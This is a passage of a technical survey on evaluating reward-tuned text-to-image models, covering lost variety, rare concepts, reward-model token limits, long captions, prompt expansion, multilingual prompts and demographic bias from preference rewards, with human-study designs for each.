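λᵢ and μᵢ are the amounts of variation in the base and tuned models' images along the i-th main direction. Squaring the difference makes a gain in variety count the same as a loss, so the direction of the change needs a separate check.

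*GARDO* measures variety more directly. He and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval-style prompts, then generated four images for each DrawBench prompt and converted each image to a vector with the image model DINOv3. The variety score is the average distance between the vectors for the same prompt, where distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, apparently multiplied by 100. ImageReward and HPSv3 in the table are preference models that weren't used as the tuning reward.

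| Model | GenEval | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.63 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Flow-GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 0.73 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Flow-GRPO, penalty | 0.81 | 0.97 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |
| DiffusionNFT, no penalty | 0.94 | 0.62 | 5.66 | 11.8 |
| DiffusionNFT, penalty | 0.72 | 1.14 | 11.51 | 13.9 |
| GARDO with DiffusionNFT | 0.95 | 1.10 | 12.17 | 14.6 |

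The models in the last two rows both beat the base model on ImageReward and HPSv3, yet each lost about a third of its variety. A developer who checked only for falling preference scores would have missed this loss. The penalty preserved variety much better with Flow-GRPO than with DiffusionNFT, so using it does not guarantee that a model keeps its variety.

GARDO's own variety score of 25.0 should be treated with more caution. The method applies the penalty mainly to images whose reward looks suspiciously high compared with the scores from two other reward models. It also strengthens the training signal for good images that lie far from their neighbours, as measured with DINOv3. The variety score is therefore close to something GARDO was tuned to raise, and it could rise without people seeing more variety. He and colleagues report only automatic metrics, so nobody has checked whether human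 raters see more variety.

Mistakes can also raise the variety score. If a prompt asks for a cat and one of four images shows a dog, the average distance between the images goes up. A base model that often gets prompts wrong may look varied partly for that reason, and tuning that removes the errors would seem to reduce variety. A human study can avoid this by discarding the images that don't match the prompt and comparing variety among the rest.

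He et al. also found that tuning made an unusual request easier in one case. They tuned models on prompts for one to nine objects and tested them on prompts for ten. Accuracy was 1% for the base model, 28% for Flow-GRPO without a penalty and 38% for GARDO. The table shows that Flow-GRPO without a penalty lost 29% of its variety, which is a good reason to test ability and variety separately.

### Variety across prompts

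Chen and colleagues named the problem "preference mode collapse", meaning that a tuned model converges on a narrow range of high-scoring outputs. To measure it, they built DivGenBench, which has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four dimensions. The prompts specify the variation required, so the benchmark tests whether a model can still produce it on request.

| Dimension | How the prompts vary | Measure |
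|---|---|---|
| Identity | Age, ethnicity, gender and 40 facial features | Average similarity between all pairs of faces, so lower is better |
| Style | 27 art styles applied to subjects from PartiPrompts | Share of a collection of real paintings that the generated styles cover, relative to other real paintings |
| Layout | 80 kinds of object, in groups of two to five | 1 minus the average overlap of objects between images for the same prompt |
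| Tone | 18 terms for saturation, contrast and brightness | Sum of the standard deviations of those three properties |

Only the layout measure compares images for the same prompt. The other three pool images from different prompts and don't measure whether each image matches its prompt. A model that generated bright images for "dimly lit" and dark ones for "bright" would get the same tone score as one that followed the prompts.

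The layout measure has a different fault. It divides the total overlap by the larger number of objects in the two images, so objects added by mistake are counted as variety. If two images show three boats in exactly the same places and the second wrongly adds two more, the overlap falls from 1 to 0.6.

Chen and colleagues tuned FLUX.1 on HPD v2 with HPS-v2.1 as the reward. They compared their own method, D²-Align, with the tuning methods Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO and SRPO.

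| Model | HPS-v2.1 | Face similarity | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

The two models with the highest reward are the least varied on every measure. Flow-GRPO's style coverage fell by three quarters.

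D²-Align tries to correct the reward. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered the reward for a glossy image. Their method learns a similar adjustment, as a direction in the reward model's text vectors, and applies it to every prompt during tuning. The D²-Align model was tuned less far, ending at a reward of 0.343, so some of its advantage could come from stopping earlier. A second Flow-GRPO run, which added CLIP to the reward, reached the same 0.343. Its style score was 0.133 and its tone score 0.316, better than the first run but still below the base model. Early stopping therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though the two runs had different rewards.

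The human study of diversity used 20 templates from each dimension, or 80 sets of images. Twenty evaluators chose the model that best reflected the requested variety and avoided repetition. An even split among the five models would give each 20%. On tone, the base model received 26.7% of the votes, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. On style, the base model received 18.2% and Flow-GRPO 8.6%. D²-Align received the most votes on both, with 33.7% on tone and 37.3% on style.

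Vote splitting between similar-looking models, as in the GDRO study, doesn't explain the tone result, because DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO together received fewer votes than the base model alone. The tone result is probably the clearest human evidence that reward tuning can reduce variety. However, the question covered both variety and adherence to the requested style, so we can't tell from the votes whether evaluators rejected a model because its images looked alike or because they ignored the style.

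In a separate study, 20 evaluators judged the quality of one image per model for each of 100 prompts from HPD v2, which also supplied the tuning prompts. D²-Align won 48.2% of the overall votes. Chen and colleagues also show tuned models failing to draw Iron Man and the internet meme Big Chungus, a failure they call concept forgetting. These pictures were selected, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

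### Styles that nobody requested

The prompts in DivGenBench specify particular styles. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* instead uses a habit probe, which leaves style out of the prompt and counts how often a particular style appears anyway.

In the methods the paper studies, a multimodal language model acts as a critic, looking at a faulty image and rewriting the prompt in more detail. The generator then learns from the rewritten prompt. The rewrites also add scenery. When an image for "four brown monkeys" had only three, the critic corrected the count but also put the monkeys on a mossy log in golden sunset light. To test whether generators pick up such additions, the researchers told the critic to put sunset light into every rewrite, then checked whether it appeared in the tuned models' images for prompts that hadn't asked for it.

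Sunset light appeared in 1.4% to 2.7% of the base models' images, depending on the generator. After tuning with two existing methods, it appeared in 82.1% to 99.6%. With the researchers' own method, which is meant to learn only the correction, the share stayed between 1.2% and 2.4%. Results were similar when the critic model rewarded cold light or vintage film instead.

The alignment score was a poor indicator of lost diversity because it doesn't penalise unrequested lighting. One of the existing methods raised Qwen-Image's GenEval 2 score from 31.8 to 37.6 even as sunsets came to dominate the images.

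The researchers deliberately planted the habit through a critic's rewrites, so these results don't show how often an ordinary reward causes such a habit. A multimodal language model did the counting, and its results correlated at 0.98 with those of a second automatic rater. The experiment is most useful for showing that a simple count can detect a habit taking over a model's outputs when an alignment score misses it.

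A probe can detect only the tendencies it was designed to measure. With the ordinary critic, the researchers' own method raised the share of plain backgrounds in one generator's images from 62.2% to 76.2%. The sunset probe couldn't have detected this increase, which some users would consider a loss.

Human raters could do the same count by answering a few yes-or-no questions about images from both models, such as whether the scene has sunset light or contains a person, for prompts that mention neither. Evaluators could choose the questions by first looking through a small batch of images from the tuned model, as long as the final count used new images. One image per prompt is enough to detect these recurring features, because they appear across prompts, but not to measure variety within a prompt.

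### Existing sets of rare prompts

RareBench is the usual benchmark for uncommon requests. *Score Replacement with Bounded Deviation for Rare Prompt Generation* (2025) describes RareBench as having 320 prompts, 40 in each of eight categories. Prompts in five categories describe a single object with a rare property, shape, texture, action or mixture of these, and prompts in the other three describe several objects. GPT-4o scores how well each image matches its prompt, and the paper adds a human study.

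Most recent work with RareBench tries to improve how generators handle rare prompts and doesn't compare a base model with its reward-tuned version. *ADAPT* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2026), for instance, improves results without further training. RareBench would still suit a tuning study, but its forty prompts per category are too few to detect a modest decline in a single category, and it covers unusual attributes and combinations more than unusual objects or art styles. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) adds separate tests for style and scene.

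RareBench also includes no common prompts for comparison. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) uses T2I-CompBench for more common prompts, but the two suites differ in wording and difficulty as well as rarity. *RADIANCE* (2026) makes a different, neater comparison by reducing each of T2I-CompBench's multi-object prompts to its first object. A model that draws the object alone but fails on the full prompt has trouble with the combination, not the object.

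### Building a rare-concept set

The first step is to count how often candidate objects, styles and combinations occur in the base model's training captions, or in a large public collection if those are private. Combinations such as "a furry teapot" should be counted separately from their parts. A person should check the matches, since "crane" in many captions means the machine rather than the bird. It also helps to count occurrences in the tuning prompts and preference data, because a concept such as dragons may be rare in photo captions but common in DiffusionDB prompts.

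Next, people should use reference photos to confirm that the base model can draw each concept, because tuning can't remove a concept that the base model never draws. The researchers might generate eight images per concept with the base model and keep the concepts that it draws correctly in at least five.

The final comparison then needs new base images. Suppose the base model draws a pangolin correctly half the time. Batches of eight images that pass the five-out-of-eight rule will average 69% correct, only because the rule excludes batches with lower scores. Reusing those images would make an equally good tuned model look 19 points worse on average.

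Each rare prompt also needs a common counterpart with otherwise identical wording, such as "a pangolin crossing a road" and "a dog crossing a road". The figures in this invented example are the share of images that people judged correct.

| | Base | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare prompts | 70% | 55% | −15 points |
| Common prompts | 90% | 92% | +2 points |

The rare prompts scored 17 points lower than expected from the results on common prompts. If both had fallen by 15 points, the problem would be a general loss of alignment. Scores on the common prompts have little room to rise, so they couldn't show a large gain.

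When an image fails, raters should also record what the tuned model drew. If most of the failed images for a pangolin prompt show armadillos or dogs, tuning has shifted the output towards more familiar animals. If they show pangolins with five legs, the model can still draw pangolins but gets their anatomy wrong. This pattern is easier to see with several images per prompt, and a later section covers how many to use.

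### When users may want less variety

A developer could reply that variety is overrated. Someone who needs one picture of a rabbit may be better served by a model that draws the same excellent rabbit every time than by one that draws four different rabbits, two of them deformed. Some of the variety that tuning removes is bad images, which users don't want.

This is a fair objection to treating a lower variety score as damage in itself. It has less force against Chen and colleagues' human study, where the prompts explicitly asked for different faces, styles and lighting. A narrower default matters less if users can still get something else by asking, but they can't if the model doesn't follow those requests.

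Individual preferences can also fail to reveal a problem for users as a group. If a thousand people ask for a portrait of a doctor and all receive the same man, each may be satisfied with the one picture they see.

A study can measure both variety and preference by showing raters a set of images from each model and asking separately which set is more varied and which they would rather have. It helps to specify the task, because variety matters a lot to a designer who wants several ideas for a poster but little to someone who will use the first image. If raters find the tuned model's set less varied but prefer it for both tasks, the developer has a reasonable case that the loss of variety did no harm on those prompts.

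The prompts should include some unfashionable or unattractive styles, such as "a child's felt-tip drawing of a horse" or "a badly lit snapshot of an office party". For these, raters should judge how well each image matches the requested style before they say which one they like. They might prefer a beautifully lit party even though it doesn't match the prompt.

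## Long captions and short user prompts

Developers now often train generators on long captions written by another model. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), for example, used such captions for about 2 million images in *Improving Long-Text Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Many image tools also use prompt expansion, in which a language model adds detail to the user's prompt before generation. A user might type "a woman in a station café", and the generator may receive 150 words about her coat, the light and the floor tiles.

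The older preference datasets mostly contain much shorter prompts. Long captions can therefore fall outside the reward model's training distribution, and short user prompts can fall outside that of a generator trained on paragraph-length captions.

### What a 77-token limit removes

PickScore and HPSv2 inherit CLIP's limit of 77 tokens. Two of these are start and end markers (*STEDiff*, 2026), which leaves 75 for the prompt. English text needs roughly four tokens for every three words, so a 150-word caption has about 200 tokens, and only about the first 56 words fit. ImageReward, which uses BLIP, has a lower limit. A copy of its code on Hugging Face cuts prompts to 35 tokens.

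The generators have limits too. Those in the last two rows come from Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DetailMaster*.

| Model | Limit in tokens | Words of a 150-word caption that fit |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 35 | About 26 |
| PickScore and HPSv2 | 77 | About 56 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL | 77 | About 56 |
| FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Up to 512 | All, unless the settings impose a lower limit |

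Suppose the café caption mentions a red umbrella at word 90. Let T(p) be the first 75 tokens of caption p. For any image x, PickScore then gives

score(x, p) = score(x, T(p))

The umbrella isn't in T(p), so changing "red" to "blue" in the caption doesn't change any image's score. An umbrella in the picture can still affect the score because it changes the image's vector, but it is scored as if the caption hadn't mentioned it.

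If the base model draws the right umbrella 40% of the time, picking the best of 16 images with PickScore should leave that figure near 40%. Tuning might even lower it, since the reward compares images with only the first 56 words of the caption. Raters would have to read the whole caption to detect that drop, which PickScore couldn't measure.

SDXL would also cut off the prompt before the mention of the umbrella. Evaluators should therefore run each prompt through the tokenizers before the study and record where the generator and the reward model cut it off.

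### Do reward models penalise detail?

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that rewards built on CLIP and BLIP give unfairly low scores to images with more detail than the prompt mentions. They describe CLIP's score roughly as

CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v; t) / √(I(t) · I(v))

Here I(t) is the information in the text, I(v) is the information in the image, and I(v; t) is what they share. If a prompt contains 4 units of information, a plain image that shows all 4 and has 9 units in total scores 4/√(4 × 9) = 0.67. A richer image with 16 units scores 4/√(4 × 16) = 0.50, although it matches the prompt just as well. This is more an analogy than a derivation, because CLIP compares vectors and doesn't measure information.

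Ba and colleagues tested the idea by generating images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo from plain prompts and from versions enriched by a language model. They apparently scored both sets of images against the plain prompts.

| Score | Images from plain prompts | Images from enriched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.340 | 0.326 |
| BLIP image–text match | 0.831 | 0.757 |
| ImageReward | 0.955 | 0.914 |
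| HPSv2 | 0.277 | 0.276 |
| PickScore | 22.034 | 22.012 |
| Aesthetic score, which ignores the prompt | 6.555 | 6.780 |

All five scores that use the prompt fell, but those from the three preference models barely changed. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, ImageReward's gap of 0.041 would predict that a person prefers the plainer image about 51% of the time.

In another test, they enriched 360,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic, generated new images, and checked how often each model ranked the new image above the one that Pick-a-Pic's users had preferred. PickScore did so 75.4% of the time, HPSv2 71.6%, ImageReward 58.0% and CLIP 52.8%. The new images came from more recent generators, which probably helped them, but the claim that reward models give low scores to detailed images still seems too strong for PickScore and HPSv2.

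Both tests also assume people would prefer the enriched image, but nobody rated those pairs. Someone who wants "a red apple" for a child's flashcard may not want an orchard behind it.

Ba and colleagues ran a human study of generators tuned on their own two rewards, with ten annotators and 300 prompts from PartiPrompts. HP scores only the image, while ICT-HP also measures how fully the image covers the prompt.

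| Tuned on | Win rate against the base model | Win rate against a PickScore-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| HP | 70.9% | 61.7% |
| ICT-HP | 67.3% | 71.4% |

HP did better than ICT-HP against the base model, but ICT-HP did better against the PickScore-tuned model. The reversal could be noise or could come from combining prompt match and visual appeal in one win rate. The results are encouraging for both rewards on PartiPrompts, but most of its prompts are short, so they provide little evidence about long captions. A reward that ignores the prompt also can't favour a red umbrella over a blue one on the grounds that the prompt asks for red.

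### Scoring a caption sentence by sentence

Scoring an image against each sentence of a caption and averaging the results gets around the token limit, but PickScore and HPSv2 were less accurate this way than when they used only the first 77 tokens. Liu, Du and colleagues tested this by using reward models to find the right image for a caption among 5,000. PickScore found it for 54.0% of captions with the first 77 tokens and 31.8% with the average over all sentences. HPSv2 fell from 42.3% to 16.7%.

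Their explanation starts from the fact that the text vectors of different prompts all point partly in the same direction, V. The score therefore has two parts:

score = image · c + η (image · V)

The vector c is the prompt's vector with V removed, and η is the amount of V in the prompt's vector. The first part measures how well the image fits this particular prompt. The second mostly measures whether the image is detailed and well composed, almost regardless of the prompt. Without the second part, PickScore's accuracy was 67.6% with the first 77 tokens and 64.0% with averaging. Averaging therefore reduces accuracy only a little once V is removed, perhaps because averaging partly cancels the parts specific to each sentence but keeps the part they share.

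The second part is also a plausible cause of overoptimisation, since it pushes the images for every prompt towards the same look. When Liu, Du and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with both parts at full weight, the images took on similar patterns regardless of the caption. Image quality was poor without the second part, so they kept it at a weight of 0.3. They also trained a new reward, Denscore, to score captions by sentence.

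Their results still show signs of a problem with longer reward tuning. Between 1,250 and 3,750 steps, the prompt-specific part of Denscore rose from 32.8 to 35.3, but VQAScore, a separate automatic measure of alignment, barely changed (87.1 to 87.2), and the Fréchet Inception Distance worsened from 19.6 to 24.3. GPT-4o judged the later version a better match than the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 668 of 1,000 comparisons and a worse one in 195. But that version had also had ordinary training on long captions, so the reward alone doesn't explain the improvement. Human ratings of fidelity at the two steps would show whether the extra tuning did harm.

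### Suites of long captions

Jiao and colleagues compare prompt lengths across several suites. The last column is the share of an average-length prompt that fits in CLIP's 75 usable tokens.

| Suite | Prompts | Average tokens | Share that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2I-CompBench | 6,000 | 13 | All |
| DPG-Bench | 1,065 | 84 | 89% |
| DensePrompts | 7,061 | 100 | 75% |
| DetailMaster | 4,116 | 285 | 26% |

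DPG-Bench is the usual choice for long prompts, but its average prompt only just exceeds CLIP's token limit. Every prompt in DetailMaster has at least 100 tokens, so a CLIP-based reward would cut off part of each one.

Jiao and colleagues built DetailMaster from human captions of real photographs, using models to add the attributes, positions, lighting and relationships visible in each photo. They deliberately overloaded the prompts with detail and describe them as a stand-in for professional requests, not ordinary user behaviour. Each prompt has about 18 annotations that an evaluator can check.

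The evaluation covered 19 generators. GPT Image-1, one of the strongest, got 59% of object attributes and 54% of positions right, while SDXL got 24% and 11%. For the ten models in the length analysis, accuracy fell as prompts grew longer. All of these scores are automatic, and although two experts checked 400 of the annotations, they didn't rate any generated images.

A higher token limit doesn't by itself make a generator good at long captions. Jiao and colleagues trained four versions of a modified SDXL, combining a limit of 77 or 512 tokens with short or long training prompts. The share of correct relationships was 8.4% with the lower limit and short prompts. Raising only the limit gave 10.1%, lengthening only the prompts gave 10.7%, and doing both gave 13.1%. They conclude that long training prompts matter more than the limit, though the higher limit helped more for background and style.

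Long captions can also reduce fidelity before any reward tuning. *Paragraph-to-Image Generation with Information-Enriched Diffusion Model* (2023) describes raising the token limit of DeepFloyd-IF, an earlier generator. At around 512 tokens, the model's images became cartoonish and left out objects such as a table.

*Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) tested four current commercial generators on 48 descriptions of real photographs. Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 84.8 out of 100, FLUX.2 82.3, Ideogram 3.0 65.7 and Hunyuan 3.0 63.3.

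The benchmark relies on automatic judges at every stage. One language model chose the 48 hardest descriptions from about 7,000. GPT-5.4-Pro looked at each image and wrote weighted criteria for it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judged whether the image met them. Abdoli and colleagues acknowledge that this judge belongs to the same model family as the top-ranked generator and that they didn't run the planned human check.

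Their worked examples suggest that the check was needed. In a prompt for swimmers on starting blocks numbered 5 to 8, correct numbering was worth 10 points for Hunyuan, 9 for Ideogram and 8 for Gemini, although Abdoli and colleagues say the weights are the same for every system. They also write that all four systems got the address on a mailbox right, but their table lists a missing digit for Ideogram. Small differences, such as the 2.5 points between the top two systems, therefore mean little.

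Few studies, if any, have had people compare a reward-tuned generator with its base model on captions of this length.

### Rating a long caption claim by claim

Asking raters a single question about whether the output matches the prompt works badly for a 150-word caption. Some raters will skim the caption, and those who read all of it must decide for themselves whether a missing umbrella matters more than an extra cup. Splitting the caption into claims and asking about each one works better, as GenEval 2 does with its atoms.

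In this invented example, a rater has checked one image from each model against five claims from the café caption.

| Claim | Position in caption | Within PickScore's limit | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman wears a green coat | Word 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| There is exactly one cup on the table | Word 31 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A folded newspaper lies beside the cup | Word 48 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
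| A red umbrella lies under the table | Word 90 | No | Yes | No |
| The wall clock shows ten past four | Word 130 | No | No | No |

Each image gets three claims right, so they tie overall. But the tuned model's image gets one more claim right within the reward's limit and one fewer beyond it. One pair of images is too little evidence for a conclusion, but the same pattern over a hundred captions would suggest that tuning had made the model less accurate on details that PickScore couldn't measure.

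Captions often start with the main subject and end with the background, so details that come late may be harder to generate. Comparing the tuned model with its base removes much of this problem. Evaluators can also write a second version of the caption that moves a late detail, such as an umbrella, to the first sentence, and generate new images from both models. This test is most informative if the tuning captions were long enough for PickScore to cut them off.

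A language model can draft the claims, but a person should check them against the caption before anyone sees an image. Experts who checked DetailMaster found that 2.5% of the annotations didn't agree with the final prompt. Each claim should cover one visible fact and include the expected value, such as "exactly one cup". Claims should leave out vague phrases that raters can't check consistently, such as the ending of one caption that Liu, Du and colleagues used, where the image "exudes a sense of tranquility".

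Some claims depend on others. If the woman is missing, her coat is missing too, so one error would count twice. Raters should mark the coat "not applicable", and evaluators should report missing objects separately. Jiao and colleagues separated them similarly and found that attributes became less accurate with longer prompts, even for objects that were present.

Checking a caption's claims one by one can miss errors in the image as a whole. Liu, Du and colleagues show an example in which another method split a caption about one black sofa between the left and right halves of the image and drew the sofa twice. That image might still pass every claim about the sofa's colour and cushions. Raters should therefore also judge the whole image, preferably before they see the claims, because a checklist encourages them to look for errors. They can rate fidelity without the caption, then read it and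 say which image they prefer overall. Having different raters check the claims would make the judgements more independent.

With 100 captions, 15 claims per caption, two models and three raters, the study needs 9,000 yes-or-no answers. The analysis should average the answers within each caption first, so that a caption with 30 claims doesn't count twice as much as one with 15.

### Should prompt expansion be on?

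Prompt expansion changes which prompts the study tests. "A woman in a station café" may be held out from the tuning prompts, but its expanded version may include the same golden light and shallow focus as thousands of tuning prompts. If the model was tuned on short templates, expansion can instead make a prompt less like the ones used in tuning.

The *PromptRL* experiments show how much prompt expansion can matter. Besides the GenEval scores, Wang and colleagues report four automatic scores with and without expansion. The table shows how far the DiffusionNFT model was ahead of the untuned model.

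| Score | Lead without expansion | Lead with expansion |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Text rendering | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| PickScore | 1.33 | 0.87 |
| HPS | 4.83 | 2.99 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.41 | 0.13 |

Prompt expansion improved the untuned model's results on every measure and worsened the tuned model's. A study without expansion would have greatly overstated the value of the tuning to people who use expansion.

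Expansion can also hide a loss of variety. When Wang and colleagues gave FLUX.1-dev rewritten prompts, the similarity between its images for the same request fell from about 0.92 to 0.85. If every image gets its own rewrite, a tuned model that has lost variety may still look varied because the prompts differ.

A study meant to predict what users will see should use the product's normal prompt-expansion setting. A study of how tuning changed the generator should compare the base and tuned models both with and without expansion. If money is limited, evaluators could run the less important setting on a random subset of the prompts.

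Both models should receive the same saved expansions. *PromptRL* trains the language model and the generator together, so giving each generator its own expander would compare two whole systems instead of two sets of generator weights. Raters should judge alignment against the user's original words, because the user didn't ask for details that the expansion added, such as golden light. A second set of claims from the expanded text can show whether the generator followed its actual input. Evaluators should also check that the expansion hasn't pushed part of the original request past the generator's token limit.

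Some commercial services may expand prompts and give users no way to turn this off. Abdoli and colleagues left most settings at the providers' defaults, so any built-in expansion would have been active. Researchers can still compare such services as users experience them, but they can't tell how much of any difference comes from the generator and how much from the expansion.

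## Prompts in other languages and from other cultures

Nearly all the prompts discussed so far are in English, and few ask for anything specific to one country. Tuning could make a generator worse for people in Lagos or Osaka, and a study that used only those prompts would miss it.

### Three kinds of shift

Prompts in an unfamiliar language and prompts about an unfamiliar culture test different abilities, so researchers should vary language and culture separately before combining them. The example below uses the *Schultüte*, a large paper cone of sweets that German children get on their first day of school.

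| Change | Example | What a wrong image could mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | "a red chair next to a table" | The generator is bad at colours or positions |
| Language only | "ein roter Stuhl neben einem Tisch" | It doesn't understand German |
| Culture only | "a girl with a school cone on her first day of school in Germany" | It doesn't know what a school cone looks like |
| Both | "ein Mädchen mit Schultüte an seinem ersten Schultag in Deutschland" | Either of the last two |

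Existing suites change the language, the cultural content, or both. *NeoBabel* (2025) extends GenEval and DPG-Bench to six languages but keeps their content. CUBE and CulturalFrames, described below, name cultural content in English. *SoS* (2026) changes both, using templates that name a culture and a person, translated into 13 languages. *AltDiffusion* (2023) introduced two suites in 18 languages, one general and one about culture-specific food, festivals, clothes, landmarks, painting and literature. The general suite includes only captions that a multilingual model related to CLIP matched to their photos, so it may leave out the captions that are hardest for such models.

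Language and culture don't separate completely. *Where Culture Fades* (2025) uses prompts that name no culture, in the languages of 15 regions, and counts an image as a success if it has details that suit the region. By that standard, a Japanese prompt for a wedding should produce a Japanese wedding. But someone who writes in Portuguese may live in Brazil, Portugal or Angola, so it's often unclear which details would be right. Prompts for objects such as chairs and tables are safer for testing language alone.

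### Did the reward fail, or did the base model never understand?

A tuned model that fails on Yoruba prompts may have failed on them before tuning too. To find out, researchers can translate one set of prompts into each language, generate images from the base and tuned models, and have people rate all of them. For each language L, the change is

change(L) = tuned(L) − base(L)

and the extra effect in that language is change(L) − change(English). The figures in this invented example are the share of images that match the prompt.

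| Language | Base | Tuned | Change | Extra effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 86% | +6 | – |
| Spanish | 74% | 66% | −8 | −14 |
| Yoruba | 6% | 5% | −1 | −7 |

The base model understood Spanish prompts, and tuning made it worse at following them. Its alignment with Yoruba prompts was already so low that it could hardly fall, so the −7 mostly reflects a gain in English that didn't carry over to Yoruba. Any damage from tuning there would show mainly in fidelity ratings. Giving both models the same prompts in English also confirms that the obstacle is the language, not the content.

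The Spanish loss has at least two possible causes. If all the tuning prompts were in English, the reward model never scored images for Spanish prompts, and the loss is a side effect of changing the generator's weights. If some of the tuning prompts were in Spanish, the reward model may have misinterpreted them. Researchers can test the second explanation by asking Spanish speakers to pick the better image from pairs generated by the base model, then checking how often the reward model scores the chosen image higher when given the prompt in Spanish and in English. Rates of 70% with English and 52% with Spanish would suggest that the reward model extracts very little meaning from Spanish prompts.

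Because the request is the same in every language, raters don't need to know which version the generator received. Spanish speakers can judge all the images against the Spanish text, including those made from English prompts, so the same people provide the scores for both languages.

### What rewards do to the people in a picture

Cultural damage can also appear in prompts that mention no culture, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". The most detailed evidence about what rewards favour in such images comes from *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The study used ReNO, which leaves the generator's weights unchanged and adjusts the starting noise in small steps to raise the reward of a single image. This shows which way a reward pushes images, but not how far tuning would shift a generator's output.

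To study race, they searched for starting noise that made three fast generators draw people of four racial groups in 15 occupations. The prompts named neither race nor gender. They then ran ReNO with each reward. As a baseline, they also optimised a simple measure of fine image detail that uses no training data. The table gives the share of images their classifier labelled White after optimisation.

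| Group before optimisation | Images | PickScore | ImageReward | HPS | CLIP | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 147 | 30.6% | 83.7% | 93.2% | 40.1% | 15.0% |
| Black | 461 | 8.0% | 80.5% | 86.1% | 32.8% | 10.4% |
| Latino | 78 | 24.4% | 64.1% | 88.5% | 35.9% | 33.3% |
| White | 1,114 | 78.4% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 86.6% | 90.3% |

The baseline matters because the starting noise came from an artificial search, and almost any change might return a generator to its usual output. Averaged over the three non-White groups, 20% of images became White under the baseline and 21% under PickScore, so there is little sign that PickScore favours White people overall, although it turned twice as many Asian images White as the baseline did. The averages for ImageReward and HPS were 76% and 89%, which the baseline can't explain. Minimising the HPS score instead of maximising it raised the share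 of White images that became Black from 0.2% to 16.2%.

ImageReward also turned 38.6% of images of women into images of men, compared with 8.8% for the baseline. On prompts for full-body photos that specified gender, PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual, by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

In a second experiment, Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of existing images that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person. HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even for prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person". For occupations, the score gap between women and men tended to follow the share of women in that job in the United States.

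All these results come from classifiers and reward scores, not human raters. The race classifier was a version of CLIP that compared each image with photos of people who had reported their own race. HPS is also built on CLIP, so optimisation might have changed features that both models respond to more than it changed what a person would see. The published examples include obvious changes in the people shown, but human labels for a few hundred images would give a better estimate of how common these changes are. The base generators also contributed, since 62% of the starting images showed White people even though the researchers aimed for equal numbers from each group.

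Two other studies did tune weights. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tuned a video generator on HPSv2, HPS-v2.1 and PickScore and compared it with its untuned version on prompts such as "A person is baking cookies in a cozy kitchen". They report that the balance of men and women shifted towards whichever gender the reward model scored higher, and that people's apparent gender and ethnicity became more consistent from frame to frame. Three multimodal language models supplied the labels, so this evidence is also automatic.

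Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS-v2.1 and a generator of faces on PickScore. During tuning, the faces scored higher on an automatic measure of attractiveness and became younger and more female. Even with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", using ReNO with HPS-v2.1 raised the measured attractiveness of one generator's faces from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

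Their study also suggests that human raters may not catch this drift. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces described as AI-generated, though two in each set were real photographs. Even between the two real photographs, participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher. Participants rated attractiveness after the ranking, so the ranking may have influenced those ratings and accounted for some of the link. The effect was weaker when the instructions asked about image quality instead of aesthetic preference, but it didn't disappear.

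Mannering and colleagues then used these rankings to simulate a leaderboard. Attractive generated faces beat less attractive real ones by about 124 Elo points, which means winning about two comparisons in three. In a side-by-side vote, a shift towards young, pretty faces could therefore be mistaken for an improvement in quality. A better check is to give each model prompts that don't specify age, gender or ethnicity, have people record the apparent age, gender and ethnicity of the faces it generates, and compare the proportions across models.

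### Suites rated by people who know the culture

Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) introduced CUBE in *Beyond Aesthetics*. It has 1,000 prompts about the food, landmarks and art of eight countries. They collected candidate items from the Wikidata database, filtered them with a language model, and chose popular ones by counting search results for users in each country. Each prompt is for an image of a single item, such as the Brazilian snack *pastel de angu*. Raters from each country judged images from Imagen 2 and SDXL. For faithfulness to the named dish, American food averaged 3.4 out of 5 with Imagen 2 and 3.7 with SDXL, while Brazilian food averaged 1.9 and 1.5.

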